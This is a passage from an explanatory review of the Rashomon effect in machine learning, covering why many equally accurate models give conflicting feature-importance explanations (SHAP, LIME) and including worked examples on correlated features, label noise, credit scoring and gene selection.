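Even a small tolerance can admit an enormous number of models if the model class is flexible. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), the number of these models grows as $B^N$, where $N$ is the number of people receiving a yes-or-no decision and $B$ rises from 1 to 2 as the tolerance grows. For small tolerances, $B$ is close to $\exp(\pi\sqrt{\epsilon/3})$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, $B$ is about 1.2, so there are roughly $10^{79}$ near-optimal sets of decisions for a thousand people.

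No rule gives the right tolerance for every application. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) holds back part of the training data and chooses the tolerance at which the models in the set have the highest average accuracy on that part. In one experiment, average test accuracy rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. This criterion suits a committee of models that vote on a prediction, but a lender can't use it to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model with a different explanation.

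Which models count as equally good also depends on the loss. If the loss only counts errors, two models that are wrong equally often are equally good, even if they are wrong about different people. Exponential loss penalizes confident errors very heavily. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that, with this loss, a single misclassified outlier could essentially determine which models are in the set.

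### How correlated features produce competing models

Suppose the outcome is $y=x_1+x_2+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1 and the features are standardized with correlation $\rho$. The true model gives each feature a weight of 1, and its expected squared error is 1, all of it from the noise. Now move an amount $d$ of weight from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The prediction becomes $(1+d)x_1+(1-d)x_2$, which differs from the true model's prediction by $d(x_1-x_2)$. The variance of $x_1-x_2$ is $2(1-\rho)$, so the expected squared error is

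$$
1+2d^2(1-\rho)
$$

Setting $d=1$ gives the model $2x_1$, and $d=-1$ gives $2x_2$. At a correlation of 0.99, each model has an error of 1.02, only 0.02 more than the true model's. At a correlation of 0.5, each has an error of 2.0, twice the true model's.

Permutation importance and interventional SHAP assign all the importance to $x_1$ in one of these models and to $x_2$ in the other. Yet at a correlation of 0.99, the two models' predictions typically differ by about 0.28, less than a third of the noise's standard deviation. A person could therefore receive almost the same prediction from both models but explanations that share no features.

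The data constrain other changes to the weights much more tightly. If both weights rise by $d$, the prediction changes by $d(x_1+x_2)$ and the error grows by $2d^2(1+\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.99, this increase in error is 199 times the increase from moving the same amount of weight from one feature to the other. With a tolerance of 0.02, the limits are as follows.

| Correlation | Weight that can move from one feature to the other | Amount by which both weights can rise together |
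|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

On a graph with one weight on each axis, the Rashomon set is a circle when the features are uncorrelated and a long, thin ellipse when they are strongly correlated. With more features it is an ellipsoid, the same shape in more dimensions. Semenova proved this for ridge regression, a linear method that adds a penalty of $C$ times the sum of the squared weights. If $X$ is the table of feature values, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\hat w$ is the best list of weights and the loss is the total squared error plus the penalty, the set contains every $w$ for which

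$$
(w-\hat w)^\top(X^\top X+C I)(w-\hat w)\le\epsilon
$$

Along each axis, the ellipsoid extends $\sqrt{\epsilon/(\sigma_i^2+C)}$ from the centre, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of squares of the data in that direction. It is longest where the data vary least, as they do along $x_1-x_2$ when the two features rise and fall together. If one feature exactly copies another and there is no penalty, the ellipsoid is unbounded in that direction. A penalty bounds it, but that bound comes from the penalty rather than the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a similar geometry more generally, in which the loss has ridges along which importance moves between features while the quality of the model stays the same.

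The outcomes determine the ellipsoid's centre but do not appear in the matrix that determines its size, so noisier outcomes leave the size unchanged when the tolerance is fixed. When the tolerance is a percentage of the best loss, noisier outcomes enlarge the ellipsoid. If the noise in the two-feature example had a variance of 50, a tolerance of 2% would equal 1.0, and the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ would belong to the set even at a correlation of 0.5.

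Correlation can also make it hard to tell whether a good model needs an interaction. Suppose the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99. The expected squared difference between $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ is then about 0.02, or 1% of the variance of $x_1x_2$. A model that uses $x_1x_2$, so that the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, therefore makes nearly the same predictions as one that uses $x_1^2$ instead and does not include $x_2$ at all.

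### Which causes does more data remove?

Correlated features are one of several sources of competing models. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Small samples, noisy outcomes | Reduces the multiplicity |
| Structural | A loss with several minima, unobserved variables | Leaves it in place |
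| Procedural | Random seeds, early stopping, restricted model classes | Leaves it largely to the analyst's choices |

When an analyst fits both weights in the two-feature example to $n$ cases, the standard error of $d$ is $1/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)n}$. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 0.71 for 100 cases, so $x_1$ may well get the larger weight in one sample and $x_2$ in the next. For 10,000 cases it is 0.07, and both fitted weights will be close to 1.

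A Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance does not shrink to one model as the data grow. The model $2x_1$ is 0.02 worse than the true one however many cases the analyst collects, so it always falls within a tolerance of 0.02. Parikh writes that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data, which is true of the uncertainty about which model is best but not of the set. *The Attribution Impossibility* states that even with infinite data, the ranking of two symmetric features is a coin flip, because different models in the set rank them in opposite orders.

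One structural cause is the shape of the loss. The loss of a linear regression is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point unless some features are redundant. A neural network's loss has many low points, and Parikh cites research which found that most of them are about equally low. Some of these points compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Explanations of the features can differ only between low points that compute different functions.

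The other structural cause is missing information. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with less than 5% in the second. The paper shows two fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Knowing how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish between such fits, while more early counts would add little.

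Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data can only narrow it to a range. Parikh treats this as a Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero, since all the competing models fit the observable data equally well.

Procedural causes come from how the analyst searches for a model. A network's training usually begins with random weights and stops before it reaches a minimum. A standard decision-tree algorithm chooses one question at a time without looking ahead. A better search could in principle remove procedural multiplicity, but in practice it is hard to separate from structural multiplicity, as Parikh acknowledges, because a random seed would matter much less if the loss had a single low point.

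Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying only one source of randomness in each pool. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Varying the starting weights often spread the networks' accuracies more widely, so fewer of them came close enough to the best to enter the Rashomon set. But those few often disagreed more about individual cases than the larger sets from varying the order or dropout, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.

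Restricting the model class can create ties for the most accurate model or remove them. Suppose $y=x_1+x_2+\text{noise}$ and an analyst may use only one feature. The best model with $x_1$ is $(1+\rho)x_1$, the best with $x_2$ is $(1+\rho)x_2$, and both have an expected squared error of $2-\rho^2$. They tie at every correlation, including zero, because the restriction excludes the true model. Requiring the two weights to be equal instead keeps the true model but excludes $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and every other weighted average of them. An analyst who doesn't know the true model can't tell in advance whether a restriction will create ties or remove them.

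### From noisy labels to larger Rashomon ratios

Label noise is the part of an outcome that no model could predict from the features. It includes clerical errors and chance events, such as a borrower losing a job. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, and they describe how this noise leads to larger Rashomon ratios.

Label noise first increases the variance of the loss. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and each label then has a 20% chance of being flipped. The model now appears wrong about 26% of cases, made up of 8% where it was wrong and the label stayed the same, and 18% where it was right and the label flipped. The variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. As a result, training error becomes a less reliable guide to error on new cases, and flexible models are more likely to fit quirks of the sample.

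An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class. To show this, Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four datasets and chose the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data after training it on the rest. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

The path ends with the simpler class having a larger Rashomon ratio. The number of possible models grows very quickly with complexity. A formula in Semenova's dissertation gives the number of decision trees that ten yes-or-no features allow: 42 with a depth of at most one, 14,442 with a depth of at most two and about 1.08 billion with a depth of at most three. The number of good trees grows more slowly. Semenova and colleagues calculated the ratio on 14 datasets for trees of depths one to seven, and it fell as the trees got deeper. On six datasets,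 the share of distinct prediction patterns that came from good models also fell as linear models went from one feature to four. They also proved the result for trees, under assumptions about the quality of the features and the purity of the final branches.

However, the Rashomon ratio can rise even as the set of good models shrinks. Semenova and colleagues prove that adding noise to the features raises the ratio in ridge regression, because the noise acts like a larger penalty $C$. A larger penalty shortens every axis of the ellipsoid, so the set shrinks, but the ratio rises because the class shrinks faster. The ratio measures how easily a random search of the class would find a good model, not how many explanations the data support.

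Semenova and colleagues also give a more direct argument, which keeps the class fixed. Randomly flipping labels shrinks the differences between models' expected error rates. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 12%. If each label is flipped with a probability of 20%, their expected error rates become 26% and 27.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, so a tolerance of 1.5 points admits the worse model only after the flipping.

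They tested this effect on 12 datasets with trees of depth four, flipping up to 25% of the labels and repeating each level of noise 25 times. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set grew with the noise, and so did the number of distinct patterns of predictions. The average disagreement between those patterns also tended to grow, except on two datasets that probably contained a lot of noise already. They proved that this disagreement cannot exceed

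$$
2(\hat L+\epsilon)(1-\hat L-\epsilon)+2\epsilon
$$

where $\hat L$ is the lowest error rate in the class. With a tolerance of 0.01, this ceiling is 13% when the best model has an error rate of 5%, and 45% when it has an error rate of 30%. The formula limits how far good models can disagree on clean data, but it does not show that they must disagree on noisy data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link rests mostly on experiments.

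In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compare versions of a dataset that differ in a few cases. They show that more overlap between the classes, which makes cases harder to tell apart, leads to a smaller Rashomon set. This only appears to contradict the previous result, because they use a fixed ceiling on the loss instead of a margin above the best model. In the example above, a ceiling of 15% admits both models before the flipping and neither afterwards. They argue that a fixed ceiling makes sense when a developer chooses between ways of preparing data for one task, since the standard for a good model should not change with that choice. On income data, they found that changing how missing values were filled in could raise the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14% to 24%.

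### Models that agree until conditions change

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They were concerned that these models might behave differently on data from other sources, a difference that a standard test would not reveal.

One of their cases is a neural network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They repeated this second stage ten times, changing only the random starting values, and then tested the ten models on images from a type of camera that the training data did not include.

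D'Amour and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so they compared the two spreads with a test that takes sample size into account. The test gave a z-value of 2.47, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.7% of the time.

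They also checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 30% of the eyes that a model gives a 30% risk are diseased. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar types of camera but differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic with that type of camera could get different risk estimates depending on a random number used in training. More images from the four familiar types might never show which model to prefer.

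The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, all the classifiers did worse, but some lost much more accuracy than others. The average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

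Another case from D'Amour and colleagues depends directly on correlated features. Genetic risk scores are usually linear models, and many genetic variants are nearly collinear, so analysts often keep one variant from each correlated cluster. The team built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were almost no help in choosing a score for non-British people.

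The two-feature example suggests a reason. The model $2x_1$ is nearly as good as the true one only while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are closely correlated. If their correlation is 0.99 in the training population and 0.5 in another, the model's excess error rises from 0.02 to 1.0. The true model has no excess error in either population, but the original data gave little reason to prefer it.

### When few models compete

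The Rashomon set is small when the outcomes contain little noise, the sample is large for the complexity of the models, the features are not entangled, and the true model belongs to the class. Suppose the features in the two-feature example are uncorrelated and the noise has a variance of 0.01. With a tolerance of 2% of the best loss, an analyst can move at most 0.01 of weight from one feature to the other, so every good model gives almost the same explanation. Parikh adds that the set tends to be small when a complex function determines the labels without noise, because simpler models then lose real accuracy.

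He also lists a wide gap between the classes as a condition that reduces multiplicity, but whether it does depends on how one measures the Rashomon set. Semenova considers models that only check whether one feature exceeds a threshold. If all the negative cases lie below 0.4 and all the positive cases above 0.6, every threshold between those values classifies the data perfectly. A wider gap would allow more thresholds, so the Rashomon set would be larger. But all these models use the same feature and make the same predictions on the data, so researchers sometimes count distinct patterns of predictions instead of models. That count misses cases where models rely on different features but produce the same pattern.

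The set of equally accurate models can be large even when the features are uncorrelated. In Breiman's illustration, an analyst chooses five variables out of 30. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 30 independent, standardized features plus noise. The best model for each choice of five then has exactly the same expected error, because each leaves out 25 equally useful features. More data cannot break this tie. Without the limit of five, a single model is best, but its explanation has to mention all 30 features.

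## How much do the explanations of equally accurate models differ?

The models in a large Rashomon set might all rely on the same few features, so the set's size alone does not show that their explanations differ much. Measuring the difference requires a control, because the explanation of a single model can change when the analyst switches to another explanation method or even reruns the same one. Without a control, the analyst would count these changes as differences between models.

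### One model, six methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable, because LIME returns the weights of a linear formula while SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Most instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

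Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $A$, ignoring signs. Two of the measures are

$$
\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}
$$

$$
\text{sign agreement}=\frac{|\{\,j\in T_k(A)\cap T_k(B):\ \operatorname{sign}A_j=\operatorname{sign}B_j\,\}|}{k}
$$

A third measure, rank agreement, counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Suppose one method attributes +0.4 to an applicant's debt and −0.3 to income, while another attributes −0.5 to income and −0.2 to debt, and both give every other feature smaller attributions in absolute value. For the top two features, the feature agreement is 1, the sign agreement is ½ and the rank agreement is 0.

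Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on fixed models: LIME, KernelSHAP, and four that use the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as each feature changes. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between their orderings of the features was negative for some defendants. Feature agreement is less informative here because they computed it for the top five features, and any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. Random sets have an average agreement of 0.71. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

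Some methods did agree. LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions when they explained image classifications by whole regions of the picture. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree well.

A linear model with weights $w_i$ helps explain this pattern. The plain gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case, also returns $w_i$. Gradient times input returns $w_ix_i$, as does Integrated Gradients if its starting point is zero. When $x_i$ is negative, $w_i$ and $w_ix_i$ have opposite signs, but both are faithful to the model, because $w_i$ is how much the prediction would change per unit change in the feature, and $w_ix_i$ is how much the feature adds to the current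 prediction.

Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different quantities, so a comparison between models should use the same method throughout. Practitioners have no agreed way to choose a method. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who encountered such disagreements at work how they resolved them. Half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and 36% described no clear procedure.

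### One model and one method, run repeatedly

Even a single method can give different explanations of the same model. To save time, KernelSHAP fills in the unknown features from a sample of real cases, called the background, and may try only some combinations of known and unknown features. A new sample gives slightly different attributions.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on four datasets. They explained each test case five times with random backgrounds of 100 cases and compared all ten pairs of runs. Of the five types of model they trained, the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, had the least stable lists of top features. The table shows the FT-Transformer's results on three of the datasets.

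| Dataset | Cases | Features | Runs name a different leading feature | Runs name a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On the fourth dataset, which contains census data for predicting income, the top three features differed in 24% of comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, which is used to predict serious late payment, the leading feature differed among the five runs for about two thirds of the borrowers. In a separate test on heart data with 278 features, the top three differed in about 80% of comparisons.

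The attributions changed very little between runs. When Hwang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between two runs' attributions, almost none of the distances exceeded what they would expect from random attributions of a similar size. Small changes can still reorder a list when features have similar attributions. Suppose one run gives four features 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, and the next gives them 0.08, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.09. Each attribution has changed by only 0.02, but the two runs' top-two lists have no feature in common. A reader would need to see the attributions, not just the top two features, to notice that all four were nearly tied.

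Explanations can vary between runs even when a model's prediction is confident. The FT-Transformer gave one applicant in the German data a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the size of the requested loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth among the reasons, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case, as the median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

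Unlike disagreement between models, this variation shrinks with more computation. On the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues could use all the training cases as the background and try all 256 combinations of features, and the differences between runs disappeared. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced the share of top threes that differed from 49% to 19%. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with a background of 100 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the background, 1,600 cases would take under three minutes per borrower, which is slow for a whole customer base but practical for one refused applicant who asks for reasons.

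Some shortcuts make the runs agree without making them accurate. For example, replacing the random background with representative points found by a clustering algorithm nearly removed the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the resulting top three differed from the one computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

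Hwang and colleagues also compared rerunning SHAP with retraining the model. For retraining, they changed the training seed and kept the explainer's seed fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. If researchers retrain a model on a large dataset and draw a new background sample each time, much of the disagreement between explanations may be sampling noise.

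### Contradictory reasons from good credit models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, controlled for this by using the same samples to explain every model, so two models that computed the same function would have received identical explanations.

They used three public datasets, covering missed credit card payments, serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit again) and insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, using 408 configurations of logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, with three random seeds each. They kept the 36 models with the highest validation AUC. Separately, they trained 100 models with the best configuration, varying only the random seed. They then computed SHAP values for 1,000 people under every model and compared the models in pairs.

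Their first measure counts a disagreement if the two models' top three features differ or have different signs (a sign agreement below 1, in Krishna and colleagues' terms). The second counts a contradiction if at least one feature in either top three raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

| Dataset | Disagreement among the 36 best | Disagreement when only the seed varies | Contradiction among the 36 best | Contradiction when only the seed varies |
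|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 79.4% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 59.9% | 35.6% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Insurance claims | 76.6% | 43.4% | 13.0% | 0.2% |

With five features instead of three, the contradiction rate among the 36 best credit card models rose to 55%. A customer could therefore learn from one model that a feature hurt the application and from another that it helped.

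The models' decisions were much more consistent than their explanations. If a lender accepted half of all applicants, two of these models would give different decisions for 4% to 13% of applicants. Even when models predicted nearly the same risk for a person, their explanations did not reliably agree. On the credit card and insurance data, how uncertain a prediction was had almost no correlation with how well the explanations agreed. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.58, so explanations there tended to agree less when predictions were uncertain.

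Both measures are strict. Swapping the third and fourth features counts as a disagreement, although most readers would consider the two explanations similar. A feature that ranks third in one model with an attribution of +0.05 counts as a contradiction if its attribution in the other model is −0.001, even though the second model practically ignores it.

Brunet and colleagues chose the 36 models by keeping the top 3%, which fixes how many models qualify but not how much worse than the best they may be. Each model's seed also determined which 70% of the development data it learned from, so some of the differences among the 36 come from different training cases. The 100 models that varied only in their seed all learned from the same data, so they are better evidence that the training data do not determine the explanation. Direct contradictions among the top three features of these 100 models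 were rare.

### Differences between model types

Müller and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared explanations across several datasets, models, attribution methods and measures of disagreement. They found that how much the explanations differ depends on how the analyst tunes the models' settings and measures disagreement. A percentage of disagreement therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. In the figures from Hwang and colleagues, for example, the same pairs of runs hardly differ when compared by distance, but their top three features differ in half of all cases.

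Biecek and colleagues (2023) created the Rashomon quartet, four models trained on one synthetic dataset. The linear regression, decision tree, random forest and neural network predict almost equally well, but plots of the models show different relationships between the features and the outcome. Biecek and colleagues designed the data for this demonstration, so the quartet shows that models with similar performance scores can differ in this way, but not how often they do.

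In the FICO comparison by Rudin and colleagues, which uses real credit records, seven kinds of model relied on different variables and had AUCs from about 0.76 to 0.80. Whether these models count as equally accurate depends on how much the lender would lose by using a weaker one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the weakest model improves on guessing by 0.26 and the strongest by 0.30. The weakest model's improvement is about 13% smaller, which a lender with thousands of loans would have good reason to care about. A tolerance of 1% of the best score would exclude every model with an AUC below 0.792, while a tolerance of 5% would include all seven.

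The models at the two ends of this range differ in accuracy, so it is less surprising that they use different variables. The comparison is more informative for models near the top, such as the additive risk model and logistic regression, which were almost equally accurate.

### How a tuning range selects genes

Models of different types differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes their explanations differ. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) used only logistic regression and varied a single model setting, the strength of the penalty on large weights. The models were trained to distinguish tumour samples from normal ones by the activity of 1,000 genes, using public data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Bensmail tried 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data into training and test sets.

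Random seeds don't affect this comparison, because this kind of regression has a single best solution for each penalty. The SHAP values for logistic regression also had no sampling noise. Bensmail's counts of individual genes come from LIME, which uses random samples, but SHAP showed the same dependence on the penalty.

The 10,000 models averaged 98.4% accuracy, and those with strong penalties were on average 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with weak ones. The lists of the 50 most important genes at the two extremes of penalty strength shared about 34 genes. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with strong penalties and none with weak ones, while CCK was in the top 50 in only 2 splits with strong penalties and 87 with weak ones.

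One possible reason is the way a penalty treats correlated features. For example, suppose the outcome in a linear regression depends only on $x_1$, with a weight of 1, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Both features are standardized, and the regression minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The fitted weights are as follows.

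| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

A stronger penalty shrinks both weights towards zero but also makes them more equal, so $x_2$ appears nearly as important as $x_1$ even though it has no effect of its own. Similarly, with 1,000 genes, many of which are active together, changing the penalty can reorder the genes' importance ranking.

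Researchers often train models over a range of penalties, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each did this twice on the same splits, once with a range centred on strong penalties and once with a range centred on weak ones. The two ranges gave average accuracies within 0.06 percentage points of each other. Twelve genes typical of weak penalties appeared in none of the reports from the strong-penalty range. Seven of the twelve genes typical of strong penalties, including HMGCS2, appeared in none of the reports from the weak-penalty range.

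All the reports included a core of 25 genes. If two researchers set that core aside as already known and each chose the ten best remaining candidates for laboratory work, their lists had an average of only 2.4 genes in common. Many researchers report the range of penalties they used, but readers still couldn't tell from it that another range would have sent different genes to the laboratory.

The averaged list may not describe any model. With a typical range of penalties, 43 of 50 simulated researchers reported a list that combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalized models more fully than any model they had trained. Bensmail also reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The refit most similar to the averaged list contained 23 of its 50 genes, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits.

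Bensmail treats models as equally accurate if they are within one percentage point of each other. That is generous in this task, where the average error rate is about 1.6%, because a model could make 60% more mistakes and still count as equally accurate. The observed gap is only 0.21 points, but it does not look like chance, because the strongly penalized models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. The gap is still smaller than the overall standard deviation in accuracy, which was 0.27 points. Two models can have overlapping margins of error even when one is more accurate on nearly every split, so researchers should compare them on the same splits before calling them equal.

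Bensmail averaged the explanations over 200 test patients per split for whom a separate random forest was almost undecided between tumour and normal. The genes that matter in these borderline cases may differ from those that matter for most patients.

### Can a user choose a convenient explanation?

An AutoML package trains many models automatically and returns the one that scores best. A user who dislikes that model's explanation could search the runners-up for one whose explanation they prefer. This is called x-hacking. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska et al., 2026) used 28 datasets to compare how much freedom two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, leave for x-hacking.

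They begin with the models whose score lies within a given tolerance of the best. For each feature, they calculate the share of these models that rank it among their $k$ most important, and their measure uses the feature with the largest share:

$$
\text{XHack}=1-\max_{f}\frac{\text{number of near-best models with } f \text{ in the top } k}{\text{number of near-best models}}
$$

A value of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is in the top $k$ of only 40% of the near-best models. For AutoGluon, the value was close to zero on most datasets when the tolerance was small. For H2O, it was higher and varied more between datasets. The value rose with the tolerance for both packages.

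An XHack value of zero guarantees only that all the models have at least one important feature in common. It does not rule out manipulation of the explanation, although Woźnica and colleagues write that it does. Suppose $k$ is 3 and every near-best credit model has income in its top three features. The other two may be debt and age in one model, and late payments and savings in another. XHack is zero, but a lender who prefers not to mention late payments can choose the first model.

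XHack also has an upper limit of $1-k/p$, which is 0.7 for a top three out of ten features. Each model puts $k$ of the $p$ features in its top $k$, so the average share is $k/p$ and the largest share is at least $k/p$. Because the limit depends on the number of features, values from different datasets are hard to compare, but this does not affect a comparison of the two packages on the same data.

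That comparison has other weaknesses, several of which Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge. To avoid running out of memory, they limited H2O to 20 models but set no such limit for AutoGluon. AutoGluon's near-best models included many tree-based ones that made similar predictions. Having many similar models lowers XHack, even though a user can still pick one of the unusual ones.

They also computed importance differently for the two packages, using permutation importance throughout for AutoGluon but a measure based on the network's weights for H2O's neural networks. These networks made up 12% of H2O's near-best models at a tolerance of 1% and 30% at a tolerance of 15%, so some of the rise in H2O's values may come from mixing two kinds of importance. The results show that a user's choice of package and settings can affect how many different explanations are available, but not that H2O is inherently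 easier to abuse.

The benchmark also shows that a wide tolerance can include poor models. Woźnica and colleagues used tolerances from 1% to 25% of the best score. On one set of hospital records, AutoGluon's best AUC was 0.67. A 1% tolerance would admit models with an AUC as low as 0.667, and a 25% tolerance would lower the cutoff to 0.505. A model at that lower cutoff is hardly better than guessing, so if its explanation differs from the best model's, that isn't evidence that good models disagree.

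### Where explanations agree, and the role of correlation

Explanations differ least for a dataset's dominant features. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on the diabetes and German credit data, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs. The 25 core genes appeared in every report that Bensmail simulated, whatever the range of penalties. Moderately important features are more likely to appear in some short lists but not others, and features with effects close to zero are more likely to change sign.

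Whether equally accurate models have competing explanations on a dataset also depends on the class of model. Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees on the same cancer data with different random seeds, and they gave a single explanation that included most of the genes specific to strongly penalized regressions. Most of the neural networks that Bensmail trained in the same way also gave similar explanations to each other, but a minority had attributions pointing in the opposite direction.

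Bensmail also tested whether the genes that differed between the two ends of the penalty range belonged to different known biological pathways, and found almost no such pattern, although the test could have missed small groups of genes. A researcher who reported only broad pathways might have reached the same conclusion from either end.

The clearest result about correlated features comes from linear models, where correlation widens the range of weights that good models can have. Brunet and colleagues show that in ridge regression a feature's SHAP value changes sign exactly when its weight does, so a wider range leaves more room for contradictory explanations. For two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, no penalty and a tolerance of $\epsilon$ on the average squared error, each weight can move away from its best value by as much as

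$$
\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho^2}}
$$

With a tolerance of 0.02, a weight can move 0.14 from its best value when the features are uncorrelated and 0.32 when their correlation is 0.9. A weight whose best value is 0.3 therefore has the same sign in every good model if the features are uncorrelated, but can change sign at a correlation of 0.9. Raising the correlation widens the range of a weight, as raising the tolerance does. At a correlation of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.02 lets a weight move as far as a tolerance of about 0.105 would if the features were uncorrelated.

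The results on real datasets fit this account but cannot confirm it. In Brunet and colleagues' experiments, contradictions among the 36 best models were most common on the credit card data, which record each customer's payments and bills month by month. These features probably depend on each other heavily, because a customer who is late one month is often still late the next. The feature that changed sign in the example they plotted was one of these monthly payment records. However, the three datasets also differ in size, number of features and how well any model can predict the outcome, and each of these could affect the disagreement.

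## Can one explanation be right for every good model?

If two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be right for both. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, proves this as a theorem about global importance, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP value. The proof takes only a few lines, so how much the theorem matters depends on how often good models disagree in this way.

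### The impossibility argument

The preprint defines three properties of a ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, which rules out ties.

Many researchers also call SHAP attributions "complete", but they mean that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, not that they rank every pair of features.

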